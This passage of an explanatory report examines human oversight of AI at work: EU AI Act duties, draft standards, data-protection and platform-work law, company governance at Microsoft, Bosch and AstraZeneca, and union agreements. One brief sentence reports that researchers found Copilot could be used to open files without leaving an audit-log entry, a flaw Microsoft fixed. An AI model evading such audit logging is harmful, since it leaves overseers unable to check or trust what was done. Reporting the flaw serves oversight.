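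Finally, the factory protects people who override the camera. It doesn't base anyone's pay on the number of overrides. When something goes wrong, it examines decisions to agree with the camera as closely as decisions to override it, and judges both by what the inspector could have known at the time. It should still tell inspectors when they have been careless, because people make fewer errors when they have to answer for their accuracy.

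The protection can also depend on how much harm a mistake could do. An inspector may reject any part or stop the line alone, since a needless stop wastes only time and output. Passing a flagged part could put a faulty brake on the road, so an inspector who is unsure needs a colleague's agreement to pass one. The factory will have some unnecessary stops, and inspectors will have less freedom when a mistake could kill someone.

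A factory that won't pay for any of this can still use the camera, which may well find more faults than the inspector did. But the factory shouldn't then count the inspector as a safeguard against faulty brakes that the camera passes, or blame the inspector when one of those brakes fails.

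## What do laws and technical standards require?

In the EU, a company that uses AI for hiring or lending will have to provide human oversight from 2 December 2027. The standard meant to explain how is still a draft. Data protection law already restricts important decisions that no person has properly considered. The law does much less to protect the quality of the overseer's job.

### What the provider must make possible

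Article 14 of the EU's AI Act mainly applies to providers of high-risk systems, who must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Article 26 covers deployers. The European Commission's help desk for the Act publishes both texts as *Article 14* and *Article 26*.

Article 14 requires the provider to enable overseers to do five things. The examples apply them to the imaginary employer's ranking software.

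| What the overseer must be able to do | What this might mean for a recruiter |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults | Knowing that the software handles career breaks badly |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Getting a warning, or training with planted errors |
| Interpret the output correctly | Finding out what a score of 41 is based on |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Reinstating a rejected applicant |
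| Intervene, or stop the system safely | Pausing all rejections without losing any applications |

These abilities cover most of the power and knowledge that Sterz and colleagues think an effective overseer needs. Article 14 does less for self-control, because a recruiter who understands automation bias can still approve the 150th application on a Friday afternoon without checking it carefully. The article doesn't address motives, such as wanting to earn a bonus for working quickly.

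Article 14 also requires the five abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". The provider first judges what that means, and a regulator may later disagree. The article sets a required number of overseers only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

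### What the employer must do

Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. The article doesn't set a number of overseers or a minimum time per case, and it leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff. "Support" may well include enough time, since even a competent person can check little in 1.2 seconds per case, but a regulator or court would have to confirm that reading.

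More specific requirements will probably come from the provider's instructions, which the deployer has to follow. If the instructions require a recruiter to read every application before rejecting it, the employer must set aside the 100 hours a week this takes. Providers have a commercial reason to require less review, because customers buy ranking software partly to save recruiters' time.

The employer must also monitor the software, keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months, and tell applicants that it uses the software in decisions about them. If it has reason to think the software may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider and the regulator and suspend its use. The fine for a breach can be up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.

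Before using a high-risk system at work, an employer has to inform the affected workers and their representatives that they "will be subject to" its use. This clearly protects employees whom a system ranks for promotion. It less clearly protects recruiters who use software to rank applicants, because the software assesses the applicants and the recruiters only operate it. The recruiters would have a stronger case if the employer also used the software to assess their performance. Even workers who are clearly covered have only a right to be informed under this article, not a right to be consulted or to refuse.

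### The new dates

The oversight duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them. The law firm Cooley (2026) lists the old and new dates.

| High-risk systems | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring, education and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
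| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The EU delayed the rules because the technical standards were late and many countries had not yet set up their regulators. The Commission had proposed linking the start date to the availability of standards, but the final law sets fixed dates. Companies can therefore plan, but they may have to comply before the oversight standard is ready.

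Many systems will be exempt for longer. The law firm Orrick points out in *EU AI Act Update* (2026) that the rules will cover systems already on the market only if someone substantially modifies them after the new date. The exemption applies to a whole type and model, so a provider that sells its first copy of some ranking software in November 2027 can keep selling the same design, and employers that use it are exempt too. Few companies leave their software unchanged for years, so how long the exemption lasts depends largely on which updates count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

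These duties probably don't apply to the brake factory. Its camera inspects brakes but isn't a component of the car, and inspecting parts isn't one of the listed uses. The Act's main high-risk rules also no longer cover AI built into machinery. The Commission must add corresponding requirements to the separate Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and requires human supervision of "high-impact" AI, which includes systems for hiring and loan screening. But the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

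### A weaker duty to train staff

The Digital Omnibus also weakened the duty on AI literacy, the knowledge people need to use AI sensibly. This duty has applied since February 2025 to providers and deployers of all AI systems, including low-risk ones. They originally had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Now they must take measures to "support the development" of it, but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

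The European Union said the stricter duty did not suit every kind of company and was a particular burden on smaller ones. That is fair for a bakery that uses a chatbot to write adverts, but the change makes it harder to hold a company responsible for training that teaches its staff nothing, because the company has still taken a measure. Overseers of high-risk systems remain better protected, since the requirement of competence in Article 26 has not changed, but the weaker duty may be all that the AI Act offers the brake inspector.

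### The draft standard on human oversight

European standards are supposed to make the Act's general requirements specific enough to build to and test against. If a provider follows a harmonised standard cited in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that its system complies, and the European Commission explains that authorities then have to prove otherwise. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 from CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies. Both bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and an extended one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026.

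CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard supporting the Act, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates its citation in the Official Journal to 14 October 2026. The British standards body BSI explains in *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) that the standard supports Article 17. Following it does not create a presumption that people can oversee a provider's system effectively.

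The standard on oversight, prEN 18229-3, is at an earlier stage ("pr" marks a draft). The German standards body DIN published it on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. It sells the text from €105.20, but the contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is free. The headings include:

- reaction times, and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible
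- overload and conflict
- three categories of measure: reviewing results afterwards, intervening after an alert, and monitoring continuously
- awareness of automation bias, and testing for it
- functions to disregard, override or reverse an output, or bring the system to a safe state
- limits on the risk that may remain when the deployer carries out the measures

The headings cover the right subjects. Testing for automation bias could go further than Article 14, which requires only that overseers can stay aware of it. A provider might have to plant errors and count how many of them overseers catch, as the imaginary employer does. But the headings don't show who would have to run such a test, how, or what result would be good enough. They also don't show what a provider must do about overload, the subject closest to the quality of the overseer's job. No heading covers variety of work or the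 need to keep skills in practice.

The draft is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, so it would affect most employers through the provider's instructions. The European Parliament reported in October 2026 that every requested standard except EN 18286 was still in development. The final steps may be quick, because the standards bodies decided in October 2025 that a draft could be published after a positive vote at the enquiry stage, without a further formal vote. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that decision. The Commission would still have to assess the standard before the EU could cite it.

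A draft international standard, ISO/IEC 42105, offers guidance on human oversight to organisations of all types and extends an earlier document on controlling AI systems, according to *ISO/IEC DIS 42105* (2025) from ISS, Serbia's standards institute. The draft reached the international voting stage on 24 November 2025, and DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42105* (2025) gives 16 February 2026 as the end of the German comment period. Companies may find the standard useful, but following it would bring no presumption of compliance in the EU unless the European standards bodies adopted it and the EU cited it. The Commission has already decided that ISO/IEC 42001, a better-known international standard on AI management systems, doesn't match what the Act requires.

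Some people object to leaving such choices to standards bodies. How many errors an overseer should be allowed to miss is partly a political question, and companies can afford to send more experts to the meetings than trade unions or jobseekers can. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about how AI standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her inquiry found no maladministration by the Commission. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public must have access to certain harmonised standards on toy safety because such standards are part of EU law. That reasoning should help anyone who wants to read the finished oversight standard, but it doesn't obviously cover a draft.

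### When is a person meaningfully involved?

Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

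European data protection authorities state in their guidelines that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by just having someone click "confirm". The human involvement has to be meaningful, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar approach in a case about drivers whom Uber had removed from its app for suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but could not show that their role was much more than symbolic.

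Later that year, the Court of Justice extended Article 22 to some companies that only supply a score. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the lender couldn't explain the score and the agency, which could, claimed to have decided nothing.

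A provider of ranking software could be in SCHUFA's position if recruiters almost always follow its scores. The ruling doesn't set a threshold for how often they must do so, and the Joint Research Centre's experiment showed that how often recruiters override the software is a poor test on its own.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement. The Act permits more automated decisions than before, as long as the company informs people and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. It keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

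California has the most practical definition of the three. Under its privacy regulator's rules on automated decisions, a person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, review it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. An employer could check each condition for a particular recruiter, although a recruiter who meets them all may still miss most of the errors. Businesses that already use automated decision-making technology for significant decisions, including hiring and dismissal, have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

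Under all these rules, applicants generally lose the special rights that come with an automated decision once a person is meaningfully involved. Employers therefore have a reason to provide just enough human review to avoid the rules, which may leave rejected applicants worse off than if they could contest a fully automated decision.

### Stronger rules for platform work

The EU's strongest rules on oversight at work are in the Platform Work Directive, which protects people who get their work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Article 10 requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee their automated systems. At least every two years, platforms must also evaluate, with workers' representatives, how the systems' decisions affect people and their working conditions. Only a human may decide to suspend or close someone's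 account.

The directive requires overseers to have competence, training and the authority to override the system, much as the AI Act does. Unlike the AI Act, it also protects them from dismissal, discipline and other bad treatment for doing this job. This directly addresses the problem of the recruiter who follows the software because wrongly overriding it would bring more blame than following it.

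Article 11 gives platform workers the right to an explanation of decisions that affect them and, for the most serious decisions, to written reasons. They can ask for a review, and the platform must answer within two weeks. If the decision violated their rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation. Under Article 12, platforms must not use automated systems to put undue pressure on workers or endanger their physical or mental health.

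These protections cover only platform work, so they don't apply to the recruiters or the brake inspector. A directive also generally binds private companies only through national law, so a courier in a country that missed the deadline for passing that law may have to wait for protection.

In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a law on algorithmic management in workplaces in general. Algorithmic management is the use of software to allocate, monitor or assess work. Parliament wanted employers to inform and consult workers about such systems, and it wanted people to make all decisions on hiring, dismissal, pay and discipline. It also wanted to ban the use of data on workers' emotions and private conversations. The vote was 451 to 45, with 153 abstentions. Only the Commission can propose the law, and it may decline if it gives reasons.

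### Does any law protect meaningful work?

EU law has no duty to provide meaningful work comparable to its duty to provide oversight, but two directives address related aspects of work. The 1989 directive on health and safety at work requires employers to adapt work to the individual, in particular with a view to "alleviating monotonous work and work at a predetermined work-rate". A recruiter who approves rankings all day at a speed set by the software could reasonably cite this requirement. A directive on display screens requires employers to interrupt daily screen work with breaks or changes of activity.

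Both directives exist to protect health. If the recruiter is bored but healthy, it is hard to argue that the employer has broken the law. Neither directive protects skill or purpose for its own sake, so an employer could take away the judgement that made recruiting worthwhile and still comply by offering regular breaks.

Workers also have rights to be heard. Under the 1989 directive, employers must consult them about how new technology will affect their health and safety. A 2002 directive requires larger employers to inform and consult employees' representatives about decisions likely to cause substantial changes in how work is organised. Introducing software that takes over shortlisting could easily count as such a decision. The employer must listen and respond, but can then go ahead with its plan. Collective agreements sometimes give workers stronger rights.

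Two Nordic laws go further. One stated purpose of Norway's Working Environment Act is to provide the basis for a "healthy and meaningful working situation". Employers must arrange work so that people can develop professionally and personally, with emphasis on self-determination, influence and professional responsibility. As far as possible, they must also offer variety and let people see how individual tasks fit together. The Act also protects contact with colleagues. It covers most of Bankins and Formosa's five dimensions, but the main one it omits is benefit to other people. Under Sweden's Work Environment Act, employers should similarly aim to arrange work so that it offers variety, social contact, coherence between tasks and personal development.

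Meaningful work therefore has some legal protection. But phrases such as "as far as possible" make violations hard for an inspector to prove, and neither law sets out what an employer must do when AI takes over part of a job. An inspector can much more easily check whether the ranking software has a stop button.

### Should there be a law?

A good reason to legislate for better oversight jobs is that, from December 2027, an employer that provides too little oversight risks a large fine, while one that fills its recruiters' days with dull approvals usually risks nothing. Competition also discourages improvement. If the brake factory pays for the extra hours needed to make its inspectors' jobs better, a rival that doesn't can sell its brakes for less. A common rule would remove some of that advantage, at least among the companies it covers.

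One objection to a legal right to meaningful work is that governments shouldn't decide what makes work worthwhile. The philosopher Richard Arneson argued in 1987 that such a right would favour one idea of a good life over others, when some people would prefer higher pay or more free time. A law could avoid much of this problem by protecting only the opportunity to do meaningful work. But employers would still have to pay for opportunities that some staff don't want, and might recover the cost from everyone's wages.

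The objection about enforcement is harder to answer. A strict rule, such as a minimum share of varied tasks, would encourage employers to relabel tasks and would suit some jobs badly. A flexible rule may change very little. It is hard to tell from Norway and Sweden which works better, because both countries also have strong unions, and the wording of the law may have little to do with the good jobs there.

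A strict rule could also backfire. If every job that involves checking AI had to be varied and skilled, some employers would cut those jobs and leave the AI unchecked wherever the law allowed it.

These objections are much weaker against a procedural duty. Before introducing AI that substantially changes a job, an employer could be required to record which tasks workers will lose and gain, and to consult them. It would repeat the exercise a year later. The platform directive's regular evaluations are a precedent. This would not guarantee anyone a good job, and a determined employer could treat it as paperwork. But it would catch cases where an employer had never considered what its recruiters would do all day, and it would take a firm with four recruiters a few hours of meetings. The EU could start by extending the AI Act's duty to inform workers so that it clearly covers those who operate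 a high-risk system, and by requiring employers to tell them how their tasks will change.

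## What have companies and their workers put in place?

Some companies wrote detailed rules for overseeing AI before any law required them to. These rules cover oversight much better than job quality. The clearest protections for what people do at work have come from bargaining.

### Three company systems

Microsoft builds AI and sells it to other companies, so most of its rules are for product teams. Microsoft (2022) published the second version of its Responsible AI Standard, which turns its six AI principles into numbered requirements. A team must complete an impact assessment for a system early and get it approved before development starts. It must then update the assessment at least once a year, whenever someone adds a new use, and before each new stage of release.

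Human oversight is one of the Standard's goals. The team names the people who will oversee the system and lists what they need in order to interpret its behaviour, override it and stay aware of automation bias. It also chooses a method and a pass mark for testing whether they can do this in realistic conditions, and runs the test on a nearly finished version of the system. A team that builds ranking software would have to test whether recruiters can spot and reverse a bad ranking. Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider to make this possible but doesn't specify such a test.

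The Standard is weak on what happens after a failed test. The team has to agree with its reviewers on a plan for managing the gap until someone can close it, but it doesn't have to delay the release under this requirement. The Standard is stricter when there is no evidence that a system works for one of its intended uses. The team then has to either remove that use from its marketing and warn customers, fix the problem, or discontinue the system.

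Microsoft has since rewritten the Standard. According to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), a system now needs an extra "Sensitive Use" review if it could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Software that ranks job applicants would almost certainly need one. A central Office of Responsible AI works with product teams on these reviews, and a council led by Microsoft's president and its chief technology officer meets every quarter to oversee the programme. Product teams submitted more than 450 cases between July 2025 and June 2026, almost a quarter of all cases submitted since 2019.

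One of the systems reviewed was Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and schedules meetings. It requires approval before sending or changing anything, unless the user has already given permission, and it will not evaluate individual employees' performance. Any customer can test these limits by trying to get past them. The total number of reviews is much less informative, because it counts a review that stopped a product the same as one that changed nothing.

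External researchers also discovered that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving an entry in Microsoft's audit log. Microsoft repaired the log. It could check whether anyone had exploited the fault only because it had a separate logging system, where it searched more than 90 million entries and found no evidence that anyone had.

The rewritten Standard has a new chapter on AI applications that Microsoft gets from other developers and deploys itself. Teams must assess the risks, train the people who supervise the application, and enter its uses and known limits in an internal register. They "may consider" how the application could shift workflows or roles, but they are not required to.

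Advisers in Microsoft's human resources department use Copilot to summarise employees' enquiries and draft replies, which the advisers then review and finalise. Microsoft reports that they handle 20% more cases and that 72% of them use the software each month. The department also tracks satisfaction, but the published results are for throughput and use, which don't show whether the job got better.

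Bosch, the German engineering company, announced a code of ethics for AI in 2020. According to *In brief*, Bosch's summary of the code, AI should not make decisions that affect people without a "human arbiter". The code uses the same three labels for human control as the EU's guidelines: in command, in the loop and on the loop. In Bosch's version of on-the-loop control, engineers set the rules during design, the AI decides by itself, and the people affected can ask for a review afterwards.

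Bosch's example of human-on-the-loop control is emergency braking. It told RCR Wireless (*Humans should be arbiters of AI decisions*, 2020) that there is "no scope for human intervention" in the decision itself. That makes sense when a car must brake in a fraction of a second. But the EU's Expert Group also expected people to monitor a human-on-the-loop system while it runs. An employer that adopted Bosch's definition could therefore promise human-on-the-loop control and still let software reject applicants with nobody watching, as long as the applicants could appeal.

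Bosch doesn't say in the summary who hears an appeal, how quickly they must answer or what they must record. An outsider can check whether a product has an override or a way to appeal, but not whether anyone at Bosch handles appeals properly.

AstraZeneca, a drug company, gives its divisions more freedom. Its board published ethics principles for data and AI in November 2020 and then let each business area develop its own governance, provided it followed the principles. The company also paid an independent party to audit the results. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2024) is a case study of this audit, based on 12 months of observation inside the company.

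The freedom is useful because software that analyses tissue images needs different checks from software that helps the sales staff. It also makes an audit harder, because the auditor has to work out which rules apply where. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* reports that the main difficulties at AstraZeneca were familiar problems of running a large organisation, namely keeping standards consistent across divisions, deciding what the audit should cover, getting staff to change how they work, and measuring actual outcomes.

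Mökander, Sheth and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance*, describe similar difficulties and advise companies to build on the policies they already have. Three of the five authors worked for AstraZeneca, so they knew the system from the inside but also had a reason to present it favourably.

| | Microsoft | Bosch | AstraZeneca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Product teams and their reviewers, with a central office for sensitive uses | Engineers set the rules; who makes each decision depends on the kind of control | Each business area, within the board's principles |
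| What triggers a review | A new system, use or release stage; the passing of a year; possible serious harm | An appeal, if the AI decides by itself | The business area's own rules; the commissioned audit |
| What the company records | Impact assessments, overseers' duties and test results | Not specified in the summary | Depends on the business area |
| What outsiders can check | Published rules, totals and how products behave | Published definitions and whether a product allows an override or appeal | Published principles and researchers' accounts of the audit |

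None of the three publishes how many errors its overseers catch, which isn't unusual. *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (2024), based on interviews with 34 people in seven countries, found that ethics audits tend to lack measures of success and external reporting.

### What gets in practitioners' way

People who build AI mostly want to do it ethically but often don't know who is responsible or who will pay. For *Operationalising AI ethics* (2021), Morley, Kinsey and colleagues surveyed 54 practitioners and interviewed six. Of those surveyed, 91% thought ethical design was very important. One interviewee wanted to do the right thing but said, "we just don't know what that is or how to do it".

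Their companies' commitments were narrow. About 41% of respondents said their company claimed to follow principles of privacy and security, which data protection law already required. Only 7%, or about four people, said this of autonomy, the principle from which both human oversight and meaningful work derive. Respondents struggled to justify spending money on principles that no law enforced and that had no clear return.

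Responsibility was also unclear. Around a quarter of respondents thought everyone involved should be responsible, while only 13% named the executive team. Engineers who share responsibility still can't give themselves more time or delay a launch. Fewer than two-thirds felt confident that they knew whom to approach with a concern, that anyone would listen, or that they had enough time to think about the ethical implications.

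The survey respondents said they felt fairly comfortable raising concerns, but the interviewees said the opposite. Several of them mentioned Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher who left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models. She said Google fired her, while Google said she resigned. Morley and colleagues warn that people who take responsibility without support from senior managers risk retaliation and burnout. The survey had a small sample and spread by word of mouth, so its percentages are only a rough guide.

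Practitioners also wanted more specific help than they had. About 13% had used ethical design specifications, while 28% would have found them useful. The gap was much smaller for codes of conduct, which about 20% had used and 24% would have found useful. Only 6%, or about three people, had used an external ethics audit, though many respondents worked for start-ups that probably couldn't afford one.

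For *AI Ethics Principles in Practice*, Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues (2021) interviewed scientists and engineers at CSIRO, Australia's science agency. The paper reports that some systems ended up in settings their developers had not designed them for, with nobody continuing to oversee them. The interviewees disagreed about who was then accountable. Some held developers and users equally responsible, while others said developers couldn't answer for uses they didn't control.

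Companies can discuss likely misuse before building anything. techUK's *Ethics in Action* (2024) describes how the technology company Kainos held workshops, guided by a data ethicist, at the start of British defence projects. Participants considered what could go wrong if someone used a system in the wrong context, and their answers informed the tests. Kainos returned to the questions at later stages of each project. But a developer can't learn from a workshop what a customer does with the system two years later.

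More recent interviews suggest that haste has become a bigger obstacle. McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK for *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025). All worked at organisations that already used AI in their core business.

| Concern | People who raised it, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| A rush to introduce AI without properly considering the risks | 13 |
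| Departments that don't communicate | 10 |
| Unclear lines of responsibility | 10 |
| Having to trust suppliers' compliance blindly | 10 |
| Conflict between fairness and profit | 6 |
| Financial pressure on auditors to approve | 2 |

Only three people mentioned an AI council or steering committee. The participants came from the researchers' own professional networks, so these numbers can't show how many companies have gone beyond written principles. They do suggest that companies should start with how they buy AI and when they tell the staff who will use it. An employer that buys software to rank job applicants may have a good oversight policy, but the policy achieves little if the purchasing department never asks the supplier for test results and recruiters first hear about the software on the day it arrives.

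### Tools that start from the job

Several organisations have designed tools that start from people's work, whereas most company assessments start from the AI system and the harm it could do.

The Institute for the Future of Work, a British research organisation, created the Good Work Algorithmic Impact Assessment for employers. Before introducing a system, an employer identifies the people it will affect and assesses the likely effects with them, using a charter of ten features of good work, including autonomy, dignity, learning and participation. The employer then acts on the findings and keeps checking the effects after the system is introduced. If the employer with the ranking software used this assessment, it would have to ask its recruiters what they expect to lose, which Microsoft's "may consider" wording does not require.

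The Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, universities and charities, published its Guidelines for AI and Shared Prosperity in 2023. They include a job impact assessment that lists signs of opportunity and risk for workers. Employers can use it, and so can developers, who can still change the product. By the time an employer buys the ranking software, it may be too late to add a way for recruiters to set the criteria themselves.

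Fairwork, a research project partly based at Oxford, has the most demanding approach. In *AI for Fair Work Report*, Cant, Graham and colleagues (2022) set out ten principles, each with benchmarks for judging an employer. They consulted trade unions, companies, governments and academics, and gave workers' representatives the largest share of the interviews because earlier AI principles had mostly reflected the views of managers and owners.

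Two of the principles directly concern oversight and meaningful work. Cant and colleagues argue that adding a person to the decision process doesn't make automated decisions fair, and that the people affected must be able to challenge them. They also want employers to treat the arrival of AI as a chance to redesign jobs together with the people who do them. They insist that the principles are minimum standards, and that an employer that can't meet them should not use the system, however large the benefits.

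That position avoids the common trick in which those who gain from a system decide that its risks to other people are acceptable. But the principles also require decent conditions in general, including a living wage, so an employer could design excellent jobs around AI and still fail because of what it pays its cleaners. Cant and colleagues think this is correct, since good software doesn't make up for poor wages. However, the employer would learn little about its AI from a single overall result.

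Fairwork planned to score employers publicly, as it already did with companies that offer work through apps. Cant and colleagues reported that by late 2022, 33 of these companies had made more than a hundred changes in workers' favour. Some might have made the changes anyway, but a published score at least gives a company a reason to improve. In 2023 Fairwork rated Sama, whose workers label data for AI. That rating covers people who help to make AI, but it doesn't test how an employer's AI affects the jobs of its own staff.

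A completed form shows only that somebody thought about the questions. The best evidence that any of these tools works would be a published case in which an employer used one, changed its plans and then measured the effect on people's jobs.

### What workers have negotiated

A collective agreement differs from a code of ethics because the other side can enforce it. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America, the union of American screenwriters, went on strike for 148 days, partly over AI. The agreement that ended the strike was due to run until 1 May 2026 and included these terms:

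- AI can't count as a writer, and its output can't count as the source material for a script
- a studio can't require a writer to use AI
- a writer may choose to use AI if the studio agrees
- a studio must tell a writer if any material it hands over came from AI

Under the agreement, studios could still use AI to produce a draft. Studios usually pay less for a rewrite than for an original script, and a writer who adapts existing material may have to share the credit. Without the agreement, a studio could have generated a poor draft and hired a writer to rewrite it at the lower rate. Now a writer who turns an AI draft into a script gets the pay and credit of a first writer, so the studio saves much less this way.

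The agreement protects authorship through rules about pay and credit that an arbitrator can apply. It doesn't mention meaningful work, and doesn't need to, because authorship is a large part of why people become screenwriters. The disclosure rule is the hardest to enforce, because a writer may not be able to tell where a draft came from.

In December 2023, ZeniMax, a video game company that Microsoft owns, agreed to terms on AI with the union representing about 300 of its game testers. The terms built on Microsoft's six AI principles and committed ZeniMax to using AI in ways that help workers without harming them. ZeniMax must also notify the union if AI might affect the testers' work and, if asked, negotiate over the effects. The commitment to avoid harm is vague, but it is easy to check whether ZeniMax gave notice, and notice gives the testers a chance to say what would harm them in their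 jobs.

German law gives workers a stronger position through works councils, which employees elect to represent them within a company. An employer needs the council's agreement before it introduces technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. Since 2021, a council that has to assess AI has not had to prove that it needs an outside expert.

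Works councils have a veto over software that monitors staff, for example by recording every click, whether or not it changes the job. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court refused to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT through private accounts. The employer couldn't see when or how they used it, so the works council had no veto. A council may also have no veto over software that takes over the interesting half of a job but records nothing. Works councils have other rights to information and consultation about changes in how people work, but these are weaker than a veto.

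The ranking software would log recruiters' decisions, partly as proof of human review. In Germany, a works council would probably have a say over the software because of that log. The council could agree to the log on condition that every recruiter continues to fill some posts from start to finish. This would protect the job indirectly, but it may work better than a principle that nobody can enforce.

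### Does consultation lead to better results?

In 2022, the OECD surveyed 5,334 workers in manufacturing and finance in seven countries. Among those who used AI, people whose employers consulted workers or their representatives about new technology were more likely to say that AI had improved their performance and working conditions.

Consultation may not have caused the improvement. Employers that consult workers may also be better managed, choose better software or spend more on training. Companies may find it easier to consult about AI that nobody objects to. Workers who are happy with the result may also be more likely to remember being consulted.

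Finnish evidence avoids some of these problems, though it isn't about AI. In 1991 Finland gave employees of companies with at least 150 staff a right to representation on boards or advisory councils. Jarkko Harju, Simon Jäger and Benjamin Schoefer compared outcomes at companies above and below the threshold. Productivity rose slightly, while job quality improved at most a little. Because the law applied by company size, the results can't simply reflect good employers choosing to consult their workers.

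The Finnish workers gained a say in decisions but usually couldn't block them, and many already had strong unions, so the reform may have added little. A right to block ranking software could have larger effects than a seat at a meeting. Still, an employer shouldn't expect consultation alone to make its recruiters' jobs much better. It is more likely to help when recruiters know something managers don't, such as which part of the work they would most hate to lose, and when managers can still change their plans.

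### Is voluntary ethics a way to avoid regulation?

Ben Wagner, a researcher in technology policy, argued in 2018 that companies were using ethics to escape regulation. A company that publishes principles can claim that it is already dealing with the problem and that a law would be premature, while keeping the right to interpret or drop the principles itself. Critics call this "ethics washing". Wagner still saw a role for company ethics, but he wanted it to involve outsiders early and regularly, allow independent oversight, explain how the company reaches decisions and make clear that it doesn't replace legal rights.

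Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the EU's Expert Group, made a similar charge against the group's own guidelines in 2019. He had worked on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out, and complained that the final text had softened them. One was social scoring, the scoring of citizens' behaviour, which the AI Act later banned. This suggests that the guidelines didn't prevent stricter rules but were a poor substitute for them.

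Defenders of voluntary work reply that it gives lawmakers ideas and methods to adopt. Cant and colleagues argue that debates over principles have often raised the arguments that later shaped legislation, although they insist that their own principles must not replace legislation. McCormack and colleagues see the AI Act as turning many of the concerns in earlier voluntary guidelines into enforceable law. Bosch could claim some credit too, since it said in 2020 that it had decided to act before binding EU standards arrived.

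Microsoft's Standard is weaker evidence for this reply than it seems. Microsoft said in 2022 that laws had not caught up with AI's risks. Its Standard requires overseers to stay aware of the "possible tendency of over-relying" on a system's output, almost the same wording as Article 14 of the AI Act, which became law two years later. But that wording was already in the European Commission's proposal for the Act in April 2021, 14 months before Microsoft published its version, and Microsoft probably took it from there. Some of the ideas may be older, since the company's first Standard dates from 2019.

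Microsoft added a requirement to test overseers in realistic conditions before release. The draft European standard on oversight has a heading on testing for automation bias. If the final version requires such tests, Microsoft will have several years of experience with them, and publishing the results would help everyone else.

The three companies meet Wagner's conditions to different degrees. AstraZeneca comes closest on independent oversight, because it paid outsiders for an audit and let researchers watch. Microsoft explains its procedures in the most detail and lets outside firms and government institutes test some of its AI, but its own staff decide whether a product has passed the oversight test. Bosch's summary contains little beyond definitions and a promise of review. None of this shows that any of the companies wrote its principles to avoid a law. A company can also benefit from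 its principles without deceiving anyone, as AstraZeneca does when its principles strengthen its brand.

Companies have detailed procedures for human oversight but very little on the quality of jobs. The law may partly explain this, since the EU had been preparing legislation on oversight since 2021 and no comparable law was coming on job quality. Morley and colleagues found that legal duties seemed to be practitioners' main justification for spending money on ethics. When Microsoft rewrote its Standard, it analysed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws. The gap may also have other causes, since a company that sells software can build an override button into its product but can't redesign its customers' jobs. Microsoft can redesign its own staff's jobs, though, and its rules on those still use only the word "may".

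This gives some support to the charge of ethics washing, but it also suggests that voluntary practice and law often develop together. Companies develop methods when they expect to need them, and those methods then make the law easier to follow. Where no law is coming, someone else has to put pressure on companies. The game testers at ZeniMax did this by putting principles Microsoft had already published into their union contract, but most people who work with AI have no union to do the same for them.

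## How could an auditor tell whether the practices work?

Financial auditors check separately whether a control is well designed and whether people carry it out. Human oversight also needs a test of whether reviewers catch the software's mistakes, because recruiters can review every application as instructed and still miss most of them.

### From paper to results

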